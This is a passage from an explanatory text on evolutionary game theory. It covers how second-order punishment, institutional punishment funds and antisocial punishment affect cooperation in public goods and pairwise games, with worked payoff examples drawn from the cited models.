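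If disruptors can in turn exploit this tolerant public, the three behaviours can replace one another in a cycle, and disruption keeps returning. If the tolerant public can also spread among disruptors, the two may exclude defenders altogether. For this to happen, the public's advantage over disruptors, when it is rare among them, must be at least

b_D/(1 + a_D/c_A)

Here b_D is the defenders' advantage when they are rare among disruptors, a_D is their disadvantage when they are rare among the tolerant public, and c_A is the advantage of rare disruptors among that public. If all three equal 1, an advantage of 0.5 is enough to eliminate defenders, even though they would beat disruptors in a direct contest.

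Revenge after a confrontation would not produce these results alone, because the model also requires defenders to be at a disadvantage among the tolerant public when no disruptors are present. The model also assumes that the people who excuse norm-breaking are largely the same people who penalise those who confront it. Survey experiments and studies of protest give some support to each tendency separately, but nobody has tested whether the same people show both.

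## Punishing cooperators who do not punish

Second-order free-riders are the weak point of many of the models so far. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that, because of them, punishment may spread at first if punishers gain enough from it themselves, but it stays at a modest level. Second-order punishment, which means punishing the non-punishers too, seems only to move the problem up a level, because someone must give something up to do that as well.

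Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, escaped this regress with a single rule for every level. Players who follow it contribute, punish anyone who doesn't, and punish anyone who fails to punish. A player who lets a defector off breaks the same rule as the defector and is punished in the same way. The rule is stable if punishment is severe enough, but it can enforce almost any other behaviour equally well.

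A comparison of payoffs shows why. Suppose that obeying the rule costs a player k, and that everyone else follows it. Disobeying saves k but brings a fine from each of the n − 1 others, so obeying pays if

(n − 1)β > k

A player who obeys but spares one offender saves the fee γ and draws the same fines, so punishing pays if (n − 1)β > γ. What the behaviour does for the group appears in neither condition. In the five-player game, with a fine of 15 and a fee of 5, anyone who breaks the rule loses 60, whatever the rule demands:

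| What everyone must do | Payoff if all obey | Payoff of a lone offender |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute 20 | 10 | −36 |
| Burn 20 | −20 | −60 |
| Contribute nothing | 0 | −74 |

If a village shuns any family that holds a modest funeral, and anyone who keeps visiting that family, each household may ruin itself paying for lavish funerals even if all of them wish the custom would end. All three rules in the table are stable, so something other than payoffs within the group has to select the useful one. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations, for example, people moved to better-off groups and the wasteful norm disappeared.

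Second-order punishment differs from a mistaken fine because the target can avoid it by behaving differently. A contributor who is fined for not punishing can start to punish, whereas a passenger whose ticket failed to print had already paid and could not have avoided the fine by behaving better. People can avoid hostile punishment too, but only by contributing less, as the last row of the table illustrates. Under the rule in the first row, a player who contributes and punishes has a false-positive rate of zero, so the fines do not reduce the reward for contributing. Group fines are only partly avoidable, because they depend only in part on a member's own conduct.

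### Fining people who do not pay for the fund

When everyone contributes, a non-punisher looks the same as a punisher, so peers cannot tell whom to fine. A punishment fund that players pay into before the game makes the difference visible. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared this kind of fund with peer punishment in a voluntary game for groups of five. Each contribution of 1 triples in value and is shared among the other participants. Loners, who opt out of the game, earn 1. Peer punishers pay 0.7 to take 0.7 from a defector. Supporters of the fund pay 0.7 in advance, and each of them adds 0.7 to the fine on every defector in the group. In one version, contributors who don't support the fund pay the same fine as defectors.

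For a population of 100, the formulas that Sigmund and colleagues derived for a limiting case give these long-run shares:

| Punishment available | Non-punishing contributors go free | Non-punishing contributors pay fines |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | 14% support the fund | 100% support the fund |
| Peers only | 94% punish | 94% punish |
| Both | 95% punish as peers, 0.3% support the fund | 100% support the fund |

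A player whose four partners all support the fund earns 1.3 by doing the same. Contributing without supporting the fund earns 2 if this goes unpunished, so supporters decline quickly. If it draws the fine of 2.8, it earns −0.8. Peer punishers are safer because they earn 2 like any other contributor as long as nobody defects, and only chance can displace them.

Under the fine on non-supporters, a contributor who won't pay for the fund earns −0.8, while a defector in the same group earns 0.2, so a player who refuses to pay earns more by not contributing either. Sigmund and colleagues also argue that an institution should treat anyone who does not support it as a defector. Peer punishers would then be fined even though they give up some of their own payoff to enforce cooperation.

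Stability lowers everyone's earnings from 2 in a population of peer punishers to 1.3 in a population of fund supporters, a drop of 35 percent. The loss comes from the fixed charge that supporters keep paying for the fund even when there is nobody left to punish. Fines on cooperators do not add to it, since nobody is fined once everyone supports the fund.

The result holds only if players can opt out as loners, because defectors take over in every version where participation is compulsory. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out players who punish contributors out of hostility. Funds can also survive without fines on non-supporters, as the visible funds in García and Traulsen's model did.

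### How large the second fine must be

Refusing to pay for punishment is a lesser offence than defecting, so a smaller fine seems fair. In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) looked for the smallest fine that works when players interact with neighbours on a grid. Supporting the punishment fund cost 1, and contributors who didn't support it paid half of the defectors' fine. These contributors eliminated the fund's supporters when the fine on defectors was 1.99, but the supporters eliminated them when it was 2.01.

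The outcome flips because half of 1.99 is slightly less than the 1 that a player saves by not supporting the fund, and half of 2.01 is slightly more. Location doesn't affect this comparison, since Perc's institution fines offenders whoever their neighbours are. Peer punishers on a grid, who can form clusters apart from plain cooperators, can often do without second-order fines.

Perc also tracked the fund's balance. The fund could stay solvent with defectors on up to half of the grid, but not while any contributors who refused to support it survived, so in this model those contributors threaten the fund more than defectors do.

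Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, returned to well-mixed populations and dropped the loners. They also changed how the fund works. It operates only if at least a share ζ of the group supports it, and supporters then split the running costs. Fines no longer grow with the number of supporters: defectors pay β, and contributors who don't support the fund pay a fraction α of that. If everyone supports the fund, each pays ζγ instead of the full fee γ. A population of supporters is then stable if

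ζγ < αβ and c + ζγ < β

The fine on each kind of offender must exceed what that offender saves. Sharing the costs makes both conditions easier to meet. With c = 1, γ = 1, ζ = 0.5, β = 2 and α = 0.3, each supporter pays 0.5 when everyone joins in, and a contributor who stays out is fined 0.6, so the fund survives. It would not survive if each supporter had to pay the full fee of 1, because staying out would then save more than the fine.

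A population of defectors is also always stable, so the fund needs enough initial supporters to become established. With the same numbers, the payoffs for very large groups imply that supporters can displace defectors once they make up just over half of the population. If everyone else contributes without supporting the fund, supporters need to make up more than 83 percent. Below that level, too few people share the running costs, and people earn more by not supporting the fund, even after paying the fine.

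When the fine on contributors who do not support the fund is too small, they out-earn the supporters, which would normally bring down the fund and let defectors back in. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that in finite populations, for some parameter values, these non-supporters can instead take over even a very large population, provided that they start as a tiny share of it. Presumably the supporters have time to eliminate the defectors before the non-supporters become numerous enough to weaken the fund. The population then cooperates without an institution, but a single new defector could end that cooperation.

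### When plain cooperators keep defectors alive

So far, second-order fines have served to protect a system that also fines defectors. Antoci and Zarri (2011), in *Punish and Perish?*, make a more surprising claim: fining plain cooperators and nobody else can produce full cooperation. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs and recognise each other's type. Plain cooperators always cooperate and defectors never do. Punishers cooperate with everyone except defectors, and can then fine or reward the other player. Antoci and Zarri worked out where the population ends up under five kinds of punisher:

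| What punishers do after the game | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fine defectors | All defectors, or cooperators and punishers together |
| Reward plain cooperators | Endless fluctuation of all three types |
| Fine defectors and reward plain cooperators | All defectors |
| Fine defectors and plain cooperators | All defectors or all punishers, depending on the start |
| Fine plain cooperators | All punishers, whatever the start |

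As usual, second-order free-riders make the mixture in the first row fragile. To see why the last row does better, suppose that two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector exploits a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose also that the fine is 1 and the fee is 0.5.

| Player | Meets a plain cooperator | Meets a punisher | Meets a defector |
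|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Punisher | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Defectors earn more than 1 only by exploiting plain cooperators. As fines and exploitation make plain cooperators rarer, defectors lose that income, while punishers still earn 3 from one another. If punishers also fined defectors, they would earn only 0.5 from each meeting with one. In a population of punishers and defectors, punishers would then win only if they started as more than a seventh of the total.

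The fines only partly explain why defectors lose in this example. Players who refused to cooperate with defectors but fined nobody would also beat defectors. But plain cooperators would then earn as much as these players and could drift above half of the population, at which point defectors could return. The fines prevent that drift. Since these punishers never fine defectors, they are really punishing cooperation with defectors, which a plain cooperator can stop doing.

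This makes the result hard to extend to the public goods game, where nobody can withhold a contribution from a single member. Antoci and Zarri note that most of their results still hold if players learn each other's type only after deciding whether to cooperate. This result is very unlikely to be one of them, because punishers would then neither refuse defectors nor fine them. The model also has no retaliation and no defectors who punish cooperators.

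*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* defends the related idea that punishing cooperators can help to sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate unconditionally. The five-player game shows one way this could work. Suppose that conditional cooperators stop contributing for good as soon as anyone withholds. A free-rider among four of them earns 24 once and nothing afterwards, which is less than earning 10 per round by contributing if the game lasts three rounds or more. If two of the four contribute no matter what, the free-rider still collects 12 per round afterwards, and free-riding earns more than contributing however long the game lasts. If a fine persuades one of those two to become conditional, the free-rider collects only 6 per round after the first, and contributing again earns more in games of five rounds or more.

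The benefit depends on who punishes whom. A fine from a free-rider gives an unconditional contributor no reason to become more selective. Like peer punishers, conditional cooperators cannot tell an unconditional contributor from one of their own until somebody withholds a contribution. If they guess, they will fine some fellow conditional cooperators by mistake.

Experimenters have a similar difficulty. A conditional cooperator who has stopped contributing and then fines someone who still contributes would count as an antisocial punisher in Herrmann and colleagues' data, because the target gave more than the punisher. This may explain some of the antisocial punishment in the 16 cities, but probably not most of it, because contributions were lowest where antisocial punishment was most common.
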